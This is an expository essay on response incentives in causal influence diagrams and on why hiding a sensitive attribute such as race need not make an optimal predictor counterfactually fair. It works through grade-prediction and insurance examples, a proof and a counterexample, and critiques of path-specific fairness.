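# Response incentives: why hiding a sensitive attribute need not make an optimal policy fair

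## Hiding an attribute, and drawing the decision as a causal diagram

Banks, insurers and universities use statistical models to help them make decisions about people, and they often want those decisions not to depend on a characteristic such as race or gender. The obvious safeguard is to leave this *sensitive attribute* out of the model's inputs, on the reasoning that a system that does not use race as an input cannot treat people differently by race. Researchers in machine learning fairness call this rule *fairness through unawareness*. It counts a decision as fair if the sensitive attribute is not among its inputs.

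*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines the rule formally and then points out its weakness, which is that other inputs, called *proxies*, can carry the missing information. In the paper's example, an insurer predicts accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer sets premiums by car colour, it charges that group more even though it never looks at race.

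Suppose that x = αa + βu and y = γu, where a is race, u is aggression, x is the taste for red cars and y is accidents. A regression of y on x alone gives a premium that depends on x, and therefore on race. If race is added as a second input, the regression can subtract the part of x that comes from race. The premium is then (γ/β)(x − αa) = γu, which depends only on aggression. In this linear model, the insurer needs to use race to price fairly.

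That is a case where one particular model goes wrong. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Ryan Carey, Eric Langlois, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg asked when every policy that maximises the system's objective depends on the attribute, so that better training cannot help. They called this condition a *response incentive* and gave a test for it that an analyst can apply to a causal diagram. The result refutes the reasoning behind fairness through unawareness, though that phrase does not appear in the paper.

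### The grade predictor

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) explains the theory with a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades and decide whom to admit. The university wants accurate predictions, and it does not want the model to treat students differently by gender or race. The model receives each student's gender and high school, but not their race. In this example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that quality affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these.

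```
race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
high school → predicted grade → accuracy
gender → predicted grade
```

These arrows form a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of causes and effects with marked nodes for the decision and the utility it should maximise. Here the decision node is the predicted grade and the utility node is accuracy. The other nodes (race, gender, high school, education and grade) are structure nodes, which represent ordinary facts about the world. Arrows into the decision node show what information the model has when it predicts. The graph has no loops, and no arrow leaves the utility node.

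Fairness through unawareness concerns only the direct arrow from race to the predicted grade. The university has left that arrow out, but a path remains from race through high school to the prediction. Leaving out the direct arrow doesn't determine whether an optimal predictor would use that path.

Decision analysts first developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues later used them to predict how a system will behave once someone has trained it to maximise an objective, which requires more of the arrows to be causal. In an ordinary influence diagram, only the arrows downstream of the decision need a causal meaning, which is enough for comparing policies, as Carey explains in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). But race lies upstream of the prediction, so we need every arrow to be causal to ask what would have happened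 had a student's race been different.

A *policy* is a rule from inputs to decisions. The grade predictor's policy assigns a predicted grade to each combination of school and gender, and it may randomise. An *optimal policy* attains the highest possible expected utility, and there can be several. Suppose the university scores each prediction only as right or wrong, and that graduates of some school are equally likely to get either of two grades, with every other grade less likely. Then guessing either of the two is optimal, and so is tossing a coin between them. Because such ties can occur, the theory describes what *all* optimal policies have in common. It does not cover the model's architecture or training.

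### Functions, chance and interventions

The diagram alone does not fix how strongly anything affects anything else. A *structural causal influence model* adds that. It consists of the diagram plus the functions and probabilities that fix every variable except the decision. For the grade predictor:

```
high school = f₁(race, ε₁)
education   = f₂(high school, ε₂)
grade       = f₃(education, ε₃)
accuracy    = f₄(predicted grade, grade)
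```

The functions are deterministic, so all randomness comes from the background variables ε, which are independent of one another. For example, ε₁ represents everything besides race that affects which school a student attends. Race and gender have no causes in the diagram, so their values come from their own background variables. (Accuracy formally has a background variable too, but it isn't needed here.) The predicted grade has no function until a policy provides one. Once the policy is given, the background variables determine the values of all the other variables.

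This arrangement makes it easy to compute an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value and traces the effects. To compute do(race = r), we replace the function that determines race with the value r and keep every other function and background variable the same. We then solve the equations again in causal order. The school may change, and with it the education, the grade and the prediction. An intervention on high school changes education and the prediction but not race, because race is not an effect of high school.

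Intervening on a variable differs from learning its value. Carey illustrates this with a sprinkler that is on half the time and a lawn that is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. Someone who sees a healthy lawn should raise their probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9, but someone who lays healthy turf by hand should keep it at 0.5, because the turf has no effect on the sprinkler.

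A *counterfactual* question combines the two, such as "Given that this lawn is healthy, would it be healthy with the sprinkler on?" The answer depends on the model's functions, not just its probabilities. In one of Carey's models, nine lawns in ten thrive only when watered and one in ten thrives only when dry. Some of the healthy lawns are dry-loving ones whose sprinkler is off, so the answer is 90 per cent. In the other model, 10 per cent of lawns always thrive, 10 per cent never do, and 80 per cent need water. Every lawn that is healthy now would be healthy with the sprinkler on, so the answer is 100 per cent. Yet the two models give the same results in every experiment one could run on sprinkler and lawn. (The thesis prints the second model's shares as 5, 5 and 90 per cent, which do not quite match the first model's results.) Data and experiments therefore may not settle a counterfactual,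 even when the causal graph is certain. The 2020 paper uses a counterfactual standard of fairness, so it needs the full structural model.

### When one variable carries information about another

An optimal predictor does not need an input that gives it no useful information. The theory uses *d-separation* to identify such inputs without knowing the functions that relate the variables. D-separation tests whether knowing some variables in a graph blocks all information between two others. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains it using three patterns that can occur along a path.

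High school → education → grade is a *chain*. A student's high school helps predict the grade only because it affects education, so it adds nothing for someone who already knows how good the education was. Knowing the middle node blocks the path between high school and grade.

Predicted grade ← high school → education is a *fork*. The predicted grade and education are correlated because both depend on the high school. Again, knowing the middle node blocks the path, so someone who knows the school learns nothing more about education from the predicted grade.

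A *collider*, by contrast, blocks information until there is evidence about its value. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. The two are unrelated, so the path burglar → alarm ← earthquake carries no information as long as nobody knows about the alarm. Once the alarm is known to have rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. A call from the security company has the same effect, because it is evidence of the alarm. The predicted grade is a collider between gender and high school. Gender and high school are unrelated in the university's cohort, but a person who sees a prediction and knows the policy may be able to infer something about the school from the gender.

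A single blocking segment blocks a whole path. A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. For example, education d-separates race from grade. The path through high school and education is a chain, which education blocks. Another path, race → high school → predicted grade → accuracy ← grade, is blocked because accuracy is a collider and is unobserved.

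If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z under any functions and probabilities that fit the graph. If some path stays open given Z, then X and Y are dependent given Z under at least one choice of functions and probabilities, but may be independent under another.

### Counterfactual fairness

Fairness through unawareness regulates inputs. Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard for the decision itself, *counterfactual fairness*: changing a person's sensitive attribute, with its effects, would not change the distribution of their decision. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, a policy π is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

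Pr(Dₐ′ = d | pa, a) = Pr(D = d | pa, a)

where the probabilities are those that hold under π. D is the decision, a is the person's actual attribute and pa stands for the inputs the system actually received about them. Dₐ′ is the decision under the intervention do(A = a′). The equation has to hold for every decision d, every alternative value a′, and every combination of inputs and attribute that has a positive probability of occurring.

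Computing the left-hand side takes three steps. For a student of race a from a particular school, *abduction* uses what is known about the student to update the probabilities of the background variables. This includes, for example, working out which values of ε₁ would have led someone of race a to that school. *Action* then sets race to a′. Finally, *prediction* reruns the equations with the updated background variables to get a school, which may be different, and from it a predicted grade.

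Conditioning on pa uses the student's school as evidence about the student. It does not hold the school fixed, because the last step recomputes it. If the school were held fixed, any predictor that does not receive race would pass automatically, and the standard would reduce to fairness through unawareness.

Counterfactual fairness is also a demanding standard. If the policy does not randomise, the right-hand side equals 1 for the grade the student receives, so the left-hand side must equal 1 too. The policy is therefore unfair if even one set of background values that is compatible with the student and has positive probability leads to a different prediction. Favourable group averages do not change this, because counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person under a different attribute. *Demographic parity*, another common criterion, compares the distribution of predictions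 across groups.

The insurer example shows how far this departs from unawareness. A premium based on colour alone fails, because a driver who owns a red car might have owned a blue one had their race been different. A premium based on both colour and race passes, because when a changes, the formula subtracts exactly the resulting change in x, and the premium stays at γu.

### How the theory developed

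In 2019 Everitt and colleagues asked which variables a decision-maker would gain from observing and which it would gain from controlling, and called these incentives the *observation incentive* and the *intervention incentive*. They applied the observation incentive to fairness, asking whether a university's objective gave it reason to infer applicants' gender from the department they applied to. In 2020 Carey, Langlois, Everitt and Legg presented the response incentive at SafeAI, a workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, together with an account of when a system has an incentive to use its decision to control something. Their fairness example was a predictor of car accidents that receives a driver's address. The grade predictor came in 2021, when Everitt and colleagues merged the 2019 and 2020 work into a paper for the main AAAI conference. *Incentives for Responsiveness,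 Instrumental Control and Impact*, a journal-length revision of the 2020 paper, followed in June 2025 with Chris van Merwijk as a fifth author. It updates the material on response incentives and adds material on side effects and settings with several decisions. A version of the revised paper had already appeared as a chapter of Carey's thesis.

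## When every optimal policy must respond to a variable

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) introduces response incentives with the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer can take account of the number of graduate students in the class, and has a reason to. Knowing which students will fall ill would also help, but nobody knows that in advance. The lecturer knows what reviewers thought of a recent paper, but the reviews have no bearing on the test. Of these three variables, only the number of graduate students can have a response incentive, because the lecturer has both the means and a reason to respond to it.

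Formally, a policy *responds* to a variable X if there is some intervention do(X = x), and some setting ε of the background variables, for which

Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε)

Here D(ε) is the policy's decision when the background variables take the values ε, and Dₓ(ε) is its decision for the same background values when we set X to x. The background variables include any randomness in the policy, so a policy that tosses a coin does not count as responding to X just because the coin could have landed differently. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

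The word "every" matters because ties can make more than one policy optimal. Suppose two grades are equally likely at some school. A predictor that guesses the higher grade for women there and the lower one for men may well be optimal, and it responds to gender. But another optimal predictor guesses the higher grade for everyone at that school, so gender has no response incentive, and the university can switch to that predictor without losing accuracy. If a variable does have a response incentive, any policy that does not respond to it has lower expected utility.

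Optimal policies may all respond to a variable, but to different interventions on it. Suppose a predictor guesses grades at three schools. A and B are equally likely at the first, B and C at the second, and A and C at the third. For any two schools, some optimal predictor makes the same guess at both. But no guess is optimal at all three, so every optimal predictor responds to the school.

A response incentive is not necessarily bad. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers may want a system to have one on its shutdown button.

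### Reading the incentive off the diagram

The definition involves functions and probabilities that the university may not know. Carey and colleagues proved that the diagram alone determines whether a response incentive on X is possible. It is possible if and only if there are an input W and a utility node U such that:

1. a directed path leads from X to W (or X is W);
2. a directed path leads from the decision to U;
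3. the decision and the other inputs do not d-separate W from U.

A change in X must be able to reach the system through W, the decision must be able to affect U, and W must be able to carry information about U that the other inputs do not provide. An input is a *requisite observation* if the decision and the other inputs fail to d-separate it from at least one utility node downstream of the decision.

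In the grade predictor, the high school is requisite because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy contains neither gender nor the predicted grade, so knowing those two does not block it. Gender is not requisite. Knowing the predicted grade blocks the chain gender → predicted grade → accuracy. In the longer path gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy, the predicted grade is a collider, so knowing it opens the path there, but knowing the high school blocks the path at the fork.

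The list of known variables must leave out W itself. An earlier criterion, which Nielsen and Jensen proposed in 1999, conditions on all the inputs, including W. Everitt and colleagues note that, taken literally, it fails to detect that the high school is requisite, because someone who already knows the school learns nothing from hearing it again.

Everitt and colleagues restated the test in a form that is easier to apply. Delete the arrow into the decision from every input that is not requisite. The resulting graph is the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. A response incentive on X is possible if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. For the grade predictor, we delete the arrow from gender and keep the rest:

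```
race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
high school → predicted grade → accuracy
```

A response incentive is possible on race, which still leads to the predicted grade, but not on gender, which no longer leads to anything.

The two forms of the test always give the same result. A directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction must enter the decision through a requisite input W, and then X and W meet all three conditions. Conversely, suppose there is a directed path from X to a requisite input W. The reduction deletes only arrows into the decision. The path cannot contain such an arrow, because it would then go from the decision to W, and the arrow from W back to the decision would create a cycle. So the path remains in the minimal reduction, and the arrow from W extends it to the decision.

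### Why no path means no incentive

The first half of the proof supposes that the minimal reduction contains no path from X to the decision. To rule out a response incentive, we need just one optimal policy that does not respond to X. Everitt and colleagues construct one by taking any optimal policy and replacing its non-requisite inputs with fixed values, while leaving the requisite inputs unchanged. In the grade predictor, the new policy might treat every student as a woman.

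We have to check that freezing the non-requisite inputs doesn't lower expected utility. By definition, the decision and the other inputs d-separate each non-requisite input from the utility. But to freeze all of these inputs at once, we need the decision and the *requisite* inputs to d-separate the whole group from the utility. For statistical independence, the corresponding step from each input to the whole group can fail. If two inputs are exact copies of one exam score, each adds nothing given the other, but discarding both loses the score.

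The step is valid for d-separation. Suppose there were an open path from the utility to the group of non-requisite inputs. The part of the path up to the first such input contains no other member of the group, so adding the other members to the known variables cannot block it. That first input would then be requisite, which is a contradiction.

Given the requisite inputs, the expected utility of each decision therefore does not depend on the frozen inputs. A decision that is best for the fixed values is also best for the real values, so the new policy is optimal. An intervention on X can affect the decision only through inputs that the new policy no longer uses, so Dₓ(ε) = D(ε) for every x and every ε, whatever the functions and probabilities are.

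### A model that forces a response

Now suppose that the minimal reduction does contain a path from X to the decision. We need to find functions and probabilities under which every optimal policy responds to X. It isn't enough to know that W and U can be correlated, because a correlation need not change which decision is best. Carey and colleagues therefore constructed a model explicitly. In its simplest form it is:

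```
X = 1
Z = +1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each
W = X · Z
U = D · Z
```

The system sees W and chooses D from −1, 0 and 1. Since X is 1, W reveals Z. The policy D = W always earns Z² = 1, the highest possible utility, and any policy that sometimes fails to match Z earns less on average.

Setting X to 0 makes W equal to 0 whatever Z is, which destroys the information about Z. The decision is then independent of Z, so

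E[Z · Dₓ₌₀] = E[Z] · E[Dₓ₌₀] = 0

Without the intervention, every optimal policy has E[Z · D] = 1. The intervention sets W to 0, a value that never occurs naturally, so an optimal policy may make any decision there. But it must make the same decision for Z = 1 as for Z = −1, and no single decision matches both. E[Z · D] is therefore less than 1 under the intervention, so the intervention must change the decision in at least one setting of the background variables.

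The construction fits the grade diagram with small changes. Let race be fixed at 1, and let the school be race times a random sign. Education and grade copy the school, and accuracy is the predicted grade times the grade. Setting race to 0 sends the school to 0, and a predictor that sees 0 cannot reproduce the predictions of 1 and −1 that it gave before. (The intervention also sends the actual grade to 0. That doesn't matter, because the definition compares the new decision with the old decision.)

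In some diagrams the open path from W to the utility passes through a collider, as in W ← S → C ← Z → U, where the system observes C. Let S be a second random sign, W = X · S and C = S · Z. Neither W nor C alone carries any information about Z, but when X is 1, W equals S, so W · C equals Z. When X is set to 0, W is always 0 and the system can't recover Z, as before. The same construction works for paths with more colliders, using more random signs.

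### The grade predictor in numbers

In a more ordinary case, suppose race A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two schools, also numbered 0 and 1. A student's school H equals A with probability 0.8. Students pass their university course with probability 0.7 if they come from school 1 and 0.4 if they come from school 0. The model forecasts each student's probability of passing, and the university scores the forecasts by squared error.

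If the pass rate at a school is p, the expected squared error of a forecast d is (d − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest only at d = p. The optimal forecast is therefore 0.7 for school 1 and 0.4 for school 0.

To intervene on race, we also need to say how race affects each student's school. Suppose 20 per cent of students attend school 1 whatever their race, 20 per cent attend school 0 whatever their race, and 60 per cent attend the school that matches their race. A student's school then matches their race with the required probability of 0.8. Changing race from 0 to 1 moves 60 per cent of students from school 0 to school 1 and raises their forecast from 0.4 to 0.7. Race therefore has a response incentive, even though the model never receives race as an input.

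Other functions fit the same probabilities. In one, 80 per cent of students attend the school that matches their race and 20 per cent attend the other. Changing race from 0 to 1 would then raise the forecast for 80 per cent of students and lower it for the rest. But every function that fits raises the forecast for at least 60 per cent of students, because the share attending school 1 must rise from 20 to 80 per cent. The response incentive therefore does not depend on which function is true.

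The average forecast is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 for students with A = 1, and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46 for students with A = 0. The gap between the groups is 0.18.

### Value of information

The optimal forecast depends on race, even though race doesn't help to predict grades here once the model has the school. The *value of information* of a variable is the gain in attainable utility from observing it before deciding. With the school alone, the lowest attainable squared error averages 0.225 (0.21 for students from school 1 and 0.24 for those from school 0). If the university also gives the model each student's race, the best forecasts are still 0.7 and 0.4 and the error is still 0.225, so race has a response incentive but no value of information.

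No other choice of numbers would give race any value of information in this diagram. Everitt and colleagues proved that a variable can have value of information in a diagram if and only if it is a requisite observation once we add an arrow from it to the decision. (This applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since otherwise the new arrow would create a loop.) With an arrow from race to the predicted grade, race is still not requisite, because the known school blocks the path from race to education and the grade.

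A variable can also have value of information without a response incentive. Carey and colleagues mention a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. The pilot would gain a great deal from knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it. In the grade diagram, the quality of a student's education can have value of information because it can predict the grade better than the school's name does, but it cannot have a response incentive because the diagram has no path from education to the prediction. The same would be true of race if the university withheld the school's name.

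We can't tell whether a predictor's output depends on a student's race from whether the predictor would benefit from knowing it. Value of information measures what a variable would add to the existing inputs, whereas a response incentive concerns the variable's effect through those inputs.

### Admitting an incentive and having one

A diagram *admits* a response incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities for it produces one. The path test shows only whether this is possible. Whether a variable *has* a response incentive depends on the actual functions and probabilities.

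Suppose the pass rates at the two schools are 0.7 and 0.6 instead of 0.7 and 0.4, and the university scores a yes-or-no forecast as right or wrong. "Pass" is now the better forecast at both schools. The only optimal policy forecasts a pass for everyone, so it responds to neither school nor race. The unchanged diagram still admits a response incentive on race, even though race no longer has one.

Whether the incentive exists depends on the objective as well as on the students. With the same pass rates of 0.7 and 0.6, the incentive would return if forecasts were scored by squared error, because the optimal forecasts would again differ. With the yes-or-no forecast, it returns if the pass rate at school 0 falls below one half.

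Even when the diagram admits an incentive, the incentive can be absent over a whole range of pass rates. Under yes-or-no scoring, it is absent whenever both pass rates are on the same side of one half, even though school and grade are correlated throughout that range. Dependence is different, because Carey cites a theorem that variables which are not d-separated are dependent in almost all models on a graph. An analyst who finds no path can therefore rule out the incentive without knowing any numbers, but otherwise still has to look at the objective and the data.

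If the insurer who prices by car colour adds race as an input, race becomes requisite and the diagram admits a response incentive on it. But the optimal premium in the linear model depends only on aggression, so it does not respond to race. Race then has value of information but no response incentive.

### What the theory assumes, and what the revision changes

The test is reliable only if the causal diagram is accurate. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must know the causal relationships, but note that many of them follow from how designers build the system and its objective. That is true of only part of the grade diagram. The university decides what the model receives and how to score it, but whether gender affects grades is an empirical question. If it does, gender may be requisite, and the test can no longer rule out a response incentive on gender.

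Observational data may not reveal a mistake in a causal diagram. Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams that differ only in the direction of one arrow between variables upstream of the decision. Both give the same joint distribution under every policy, but only the correct one shows that the upstream cause can have a response incentive. The researchers also concede that causal diagrams struggle to represent causal relationships that change over time.

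The theory also does not measure how strong an incentive is. Under squared error, race has a response incentive whether the pass rates are 0.7 and 0.69 or 0.7 and 0.4. The average gap between the groups' forecasts would be 0.006 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, and a university might reasonably care only about the second.

The 2020 and 2021 results also do not directly cover diagrams with more than one decision. A single decision is enough to model a predictor, and Everitt and colleagues note that it can also represent choosing a complete policy for a sequential problem.

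The journal-length revision, in the version included in Carey's thesis, keeps the path test but widens the definition to allow *soft* interventions, which replace a variable's function with another function instead of a constant. This makes no difference for a single variable, because in any setting of the background variables the new function produces some value x, and do(X = x) has the same effect in that setting.

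The revised definition also applies to sets of variables, and a set can have a response incentive even when none of its members has one. Suppose a model receives two exact copies of an exam score. One optimal policy uses only the first copy and another uses only the second, so neither copy has a response incentive by itself. But every optimal policy must respond to at least one of them, so the pair has a response incentive. A diagram admits a response incentive on a set if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from at least one member of the set to the decision.

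With several decisions, an incentive at one of them can depend on the policy at the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens at 9-9, where the setting of the second dial matters only if the first is at 9. The example concerns an incentive to control something, but the same difficulty arises for response incentives. The revision therefore distinguishes four versions, depending on whether the incentive at a decision exists for all policies at the other decisions or only for some, and whether those policies have to be optimal.

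The single-decision test can still rule out all four. To apply it, we treat every decision except the one of interest as an ordinary chance variable. If the diagram then admits no response incentive on a variable, there is none in any of the four senses. The converse does not hold in general, because a path shows only that the incentive could arise under *some* policy at the other decisions, which may be a poor one.

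## From a forced response to an unfair decision

Response incentives concern individual settings of the background variables, whereas counterfactual fairness compares probabilities among people with the same race and inputs. Carey and colleagues connected the two with a theorem: some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has no response incentive. If the theorem is right, a response incentive on race makes every optimal policy unfair, so an institution that wants to be fair has to accept lower expected utility.

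With the functions given earlier for the grade predictor, 75 per cent of the students of race 0 at school 0 would have attended school 1 had their race been 1. Changing such a student's race would therefore raise the forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 with probability 0.75, so the optimal policy is unfair. A predictor given only the school is fair only if it gives both schools the same forecast. The best such forecast is the overall pass rate of 0.55, which has an average squared error of 0.2475, compared with 0.225 for the optimal policy.

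Kusner and colleagues had already proved a lemma that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. The lemma identifies the attributes with respect to which a policy *could* be unfair, perhaps through poor training, while the theorem concerns whether the objective rewards unfairness.

### Age, marital status and race in a car-accident predictor

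Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that predicts a driver's accident risk from their address and marital status. The model is not given the driver's age or race. In the example, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Age affects how many accidents happen. Marital status affects only the prediction.

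```
race → address → recorded accidents → accuracy
age → accidents → recorded accidents
address → predicted risk → accuracy
marital status → predicted risk
```

No directed path leads from age to the prediction, so by the lemma no policy can be unfair with respect to age. A policy could be unfair with respect to marital status, because a badly trained model might give married drivers lower forecasts for no reason. But marital status is not a requisite observation, so an optimal predictor can ignore it. Address is requisite, and race affects address, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race.

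Suppose that drivers in two districts all have a 0.10 chance of an accident in a given year. Officials record every accident in one district but only 60 per cent in the other. A model that minimises squared error on the records forecasts 0.10 in the first district and 0.06 in the second. If race affects which district some people live in, it also affects their forecasts, although everyone is equally likely to have an accident.

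The insurer hides both age and race from the model, but this guarantees fairness only with respect to age. That guarantee depends on the diagram, because if age affected where people live, as it probably does in most cities, the diagram would admit a response incentive on age as well.

### The proof, and a gap in it

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If race has no response incentive, then there is an optimal policy whose decision doesn't change when we change race and hold the background setting fixed. Changing race therefore doesn't change the distribution of its decisions either, whatever we know about the person, so the policy is counterfactually fair.

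For the other half, Carey and colleagues start with an optimal policy that is fair but may randomise, and use it to build an optimal policy that does not respond to the attribute. For each combination of inputs, they list, in a fixed order, the decisions the fair policy makes with positive probability. The new policy always picks the first decision on the list. The new policy is still optimal, because an optimal policy randomises only among equally good decisions. They argue that intervening on the attribute cannot change the list, and so cannot change the new policy's decision.

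That last step does not follow. Two people with the same attribute and inputs may have different inputs after the intervention, and so different lists. Fairness requires only that their new lists together contain the same decisions as the old one, so either new list may differ from it.

A small model shows that the theorem itself can fail:

```
Z = 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
A = Z
H = 0         if Z = 0 and A = 0
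H = 1 or 2    otherwise, with probability 1/2 each
```

The sensitive attribute is A. The system sees H and chooses a decision D of 0 or 1. At H = 1, it earns 1 for choosing 0 and nothing for choosing 1. At H = 2, the payoffs are reversed, and at H = 0, it earns nothing for either choice. Every optimal policy therefore chooses 0 at H = 1 and 1 at H = 2, and may do anything at H = 0.

One optimal policy tosses a coin when H = 0, and it is counterfactually fair. A person with A = 0 has H = 0, so their decision is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting A to 1 makes H equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the decision is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. A person with A = 1 also has Z = 1, so setting A to 0 changes neither H nor the decision.

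Yet every optimal policy responds to A. At H = 0, the decision cannot depend on the chance event that would have selected H = 1 or H = 2, because the system does not observe that event. If we set A to 1, the decision is 0 when the event selects H = 1 and 1 when it selects H = 2, so one of these outcomes changes the decision made at H = 0, whatever it was. A therefore has a response incentive even though a fair optimal policy exists.

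The counterexample relies on a policy that randomises. A fair deterministic policy cannot respond to the attribute, so the theorem holds if we consider only deterministic policies.

It also relies on nobody with Z = 0 having A = 1. Suppose instead that every value of the attribute can occur with every setting of the other background variables. Then the inputs a person would have after the intervention are the actual inputs of someone with the same background and the other attribute value. Fairness applies to that person too, so each list must contain the other. The lists are therefore identical, and the original proof works. An attribute with no causes in the model meets this condition if all its values occur, as race does in the numerical version of the grade predictor. Religion might not meet it in a model where children always have their parents' religion.

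The definition of a response incentive counts background settings with probability zero, but counterfactual fairness ignores them. If all optimal policies respond to an attribute only in such settings, the attribute has a response incentive but the policies may still be fair. Deleting background-variable values with probability zero from the model removes this problem.

Even without these conditions, the theorem guarantees that some optimal policy is fair if the minimal reduction has no path from race to the decision. The conditions need checking when an analyst wants to infer from a response incentive that every optimal policy is unfair.

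### Legitimate pathways

Some critics reject counterfactual fairness as a standard. Carey and colleagues cite Kilbertus and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that it classifies too many decisions as unfair. On their view, an attribute's effect may be acceptable if it passes through a *resolving variable*, a factor that the decision can legitimately use. An insurer might argue that address is a resolving variable because it is a reasonable basis for estimating risk, whatever led the driver to live there.

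*Path-specific fairness* allows for such judgements by counting only the effects along paths that someone has labelled unfair. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, explain it with college admissions. In their example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both a student's preparation for college and their admissions test score, and preparation also affects the score. A college might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation but object to the direct effect of opportunities on the score, which may reflect test coaching.

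Suppose good opportunities raise a student's score by 10 points through better preparation and by another 5 directly, through coaching. A student with poor opportunities scores 60, but would have had good ones if their race had been different. An ordinary intervention on race raises the score to 75. The path-specific calculation keeps preparation as it was and changes only the direct effect of opportunities, so the score rises to 65. If the college admits students who score at least 70, only the ordinary intervention would change its decision about this student.

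The calculation is simple once someone has labelled the paths and estimated the effects, but both tasks are hard. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) discusses an argument by Hu about an employer's decision whether to call back Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a predominantly Black high school. To test the decision for fairness, we must describe Jamal's white counterpart. If racial obstacles lowered Jamal's grades, the counterpart should have a higher average, but only by the amount due to unfair obstacles. Hu concludes that separating out this amount makes sense in theory but is hard to do in practice.

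The problem also affects response incentives, which depend on the same intervention on race. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes avoid it by changing only how a decision-maker *perceives* someone's race, for example by changing the name on a job application. That doesn't help with the accident predictor, which receives no name or other direct sign of race. We have to specify where the driver would have lived if their race had been different before we can ask whether the forecast responds to race.

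Carey and colleagues left a path-specific version of the response incentive to future work. Someone would still have to label the paths as fair or unfair, and the same path can serve different purposes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* describes two universities that both use applicants' choice of department in admissions. One wants to fit the right number of students into each department. The other wants fewer women, so it lowers the admission rate in departments that women tend to choose. In both, gender affects admission only through department choice, so the diagram of causes and inputs is the same, but the path looks fair at the first and unfair at the second.

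### Adding an observation incentive

The universities have different objectives. The first gains nothing from knowing an applicant's gender once it knows the department. The second's objective depends on gender, so it may have an observation incentive for gender (later called value of information). Everitt and colleagues argued that a system with no incentive to infer an attribute has no incentive to treat people differently because of it.

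In 2020 Carey and colleagues suggested combining the two tests. Under the combined rule, a decision problem has an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. In the accident example, the diagram allows the following:

| Attribute | Observation incentive | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Age | possible | impossible |
| Marital status | impossible | impossible |
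| Race | impossible | possible |

No attribute can have both, so the rule finds no incentive for unfairness. (The paper's explanation lists race among the attributes without a response incentive, but its own analysis shows that it must mean marital status.)

The rule gives the same verdict as Kilbertus and colleagues if address is a legitimate factor. But it also finds no problem with the insurer whose forecasts are higher in one district only because officials record more of the accidents there. Given the address, race adds no information about the records, so it has no observation incentive. If officials also recorded more accidents for drivers of one race *within* each district, address would help predict the records partly because it is evidence of race, and race could have both incentives. The combined rule can therefore detect an incentive to use address as a substitute for race, but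 not the harm done when address itself skews the records.

The rule also differs from counterfactual fairness, because it permits the optimal grade predictor, which is not counterfactually fair. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues described value of information as less closely related to counterfactual fairness.

### The cost of insisting on fairness

Nilforoshan and colleagues instead object to counterfactual fairness because its consequences may be bad by almost anyone's standards. They also criticise path-specific fairness and a family of definitions that compare people by what would happen to them under each decision. One of these, *counterfactual equalized odds*, requires a college to admit the same proportion of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

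They prove that such constraints almost always lead to policies that are *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that some other feasible policy is better under every utility function in a given family. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains the term this way and reaches a similar conclusion about several popular definitions of fairness. "Almost always" means that the exceptions form a negligible set in the space of possible distributions.

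In the admissions example, the college has a limited number of places and sees each applicant's race and test score. The value of admitting an applicant is

u = Pr(graduates if admitted) + λ · (1 if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

where λ is zero or positive and measures how much someone values diversity relative to graduation. People may disagree about λ. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the fair policy generally produces both fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could otherwise achieve, so all of them would prefer the same alternative. Under one prominent definition, the college has to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their race or qualifications.

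A simple case shows how counterfactual fairness can have this effect. Suppose there are two races and two scores, and any applicant might have had either score if their race had been different. Fairness then makes the admission probability for each combination of race and score a weighted average of the two probabilities for the other race. The largest of the four probabilities is therefore an average of two numbers no larger than itself, so both must equal it. Each of those is an average of the two probabilities for the first race, so these must also equal the maximum. All four probabilities are the same, so the college is admitting applicants by lottery.

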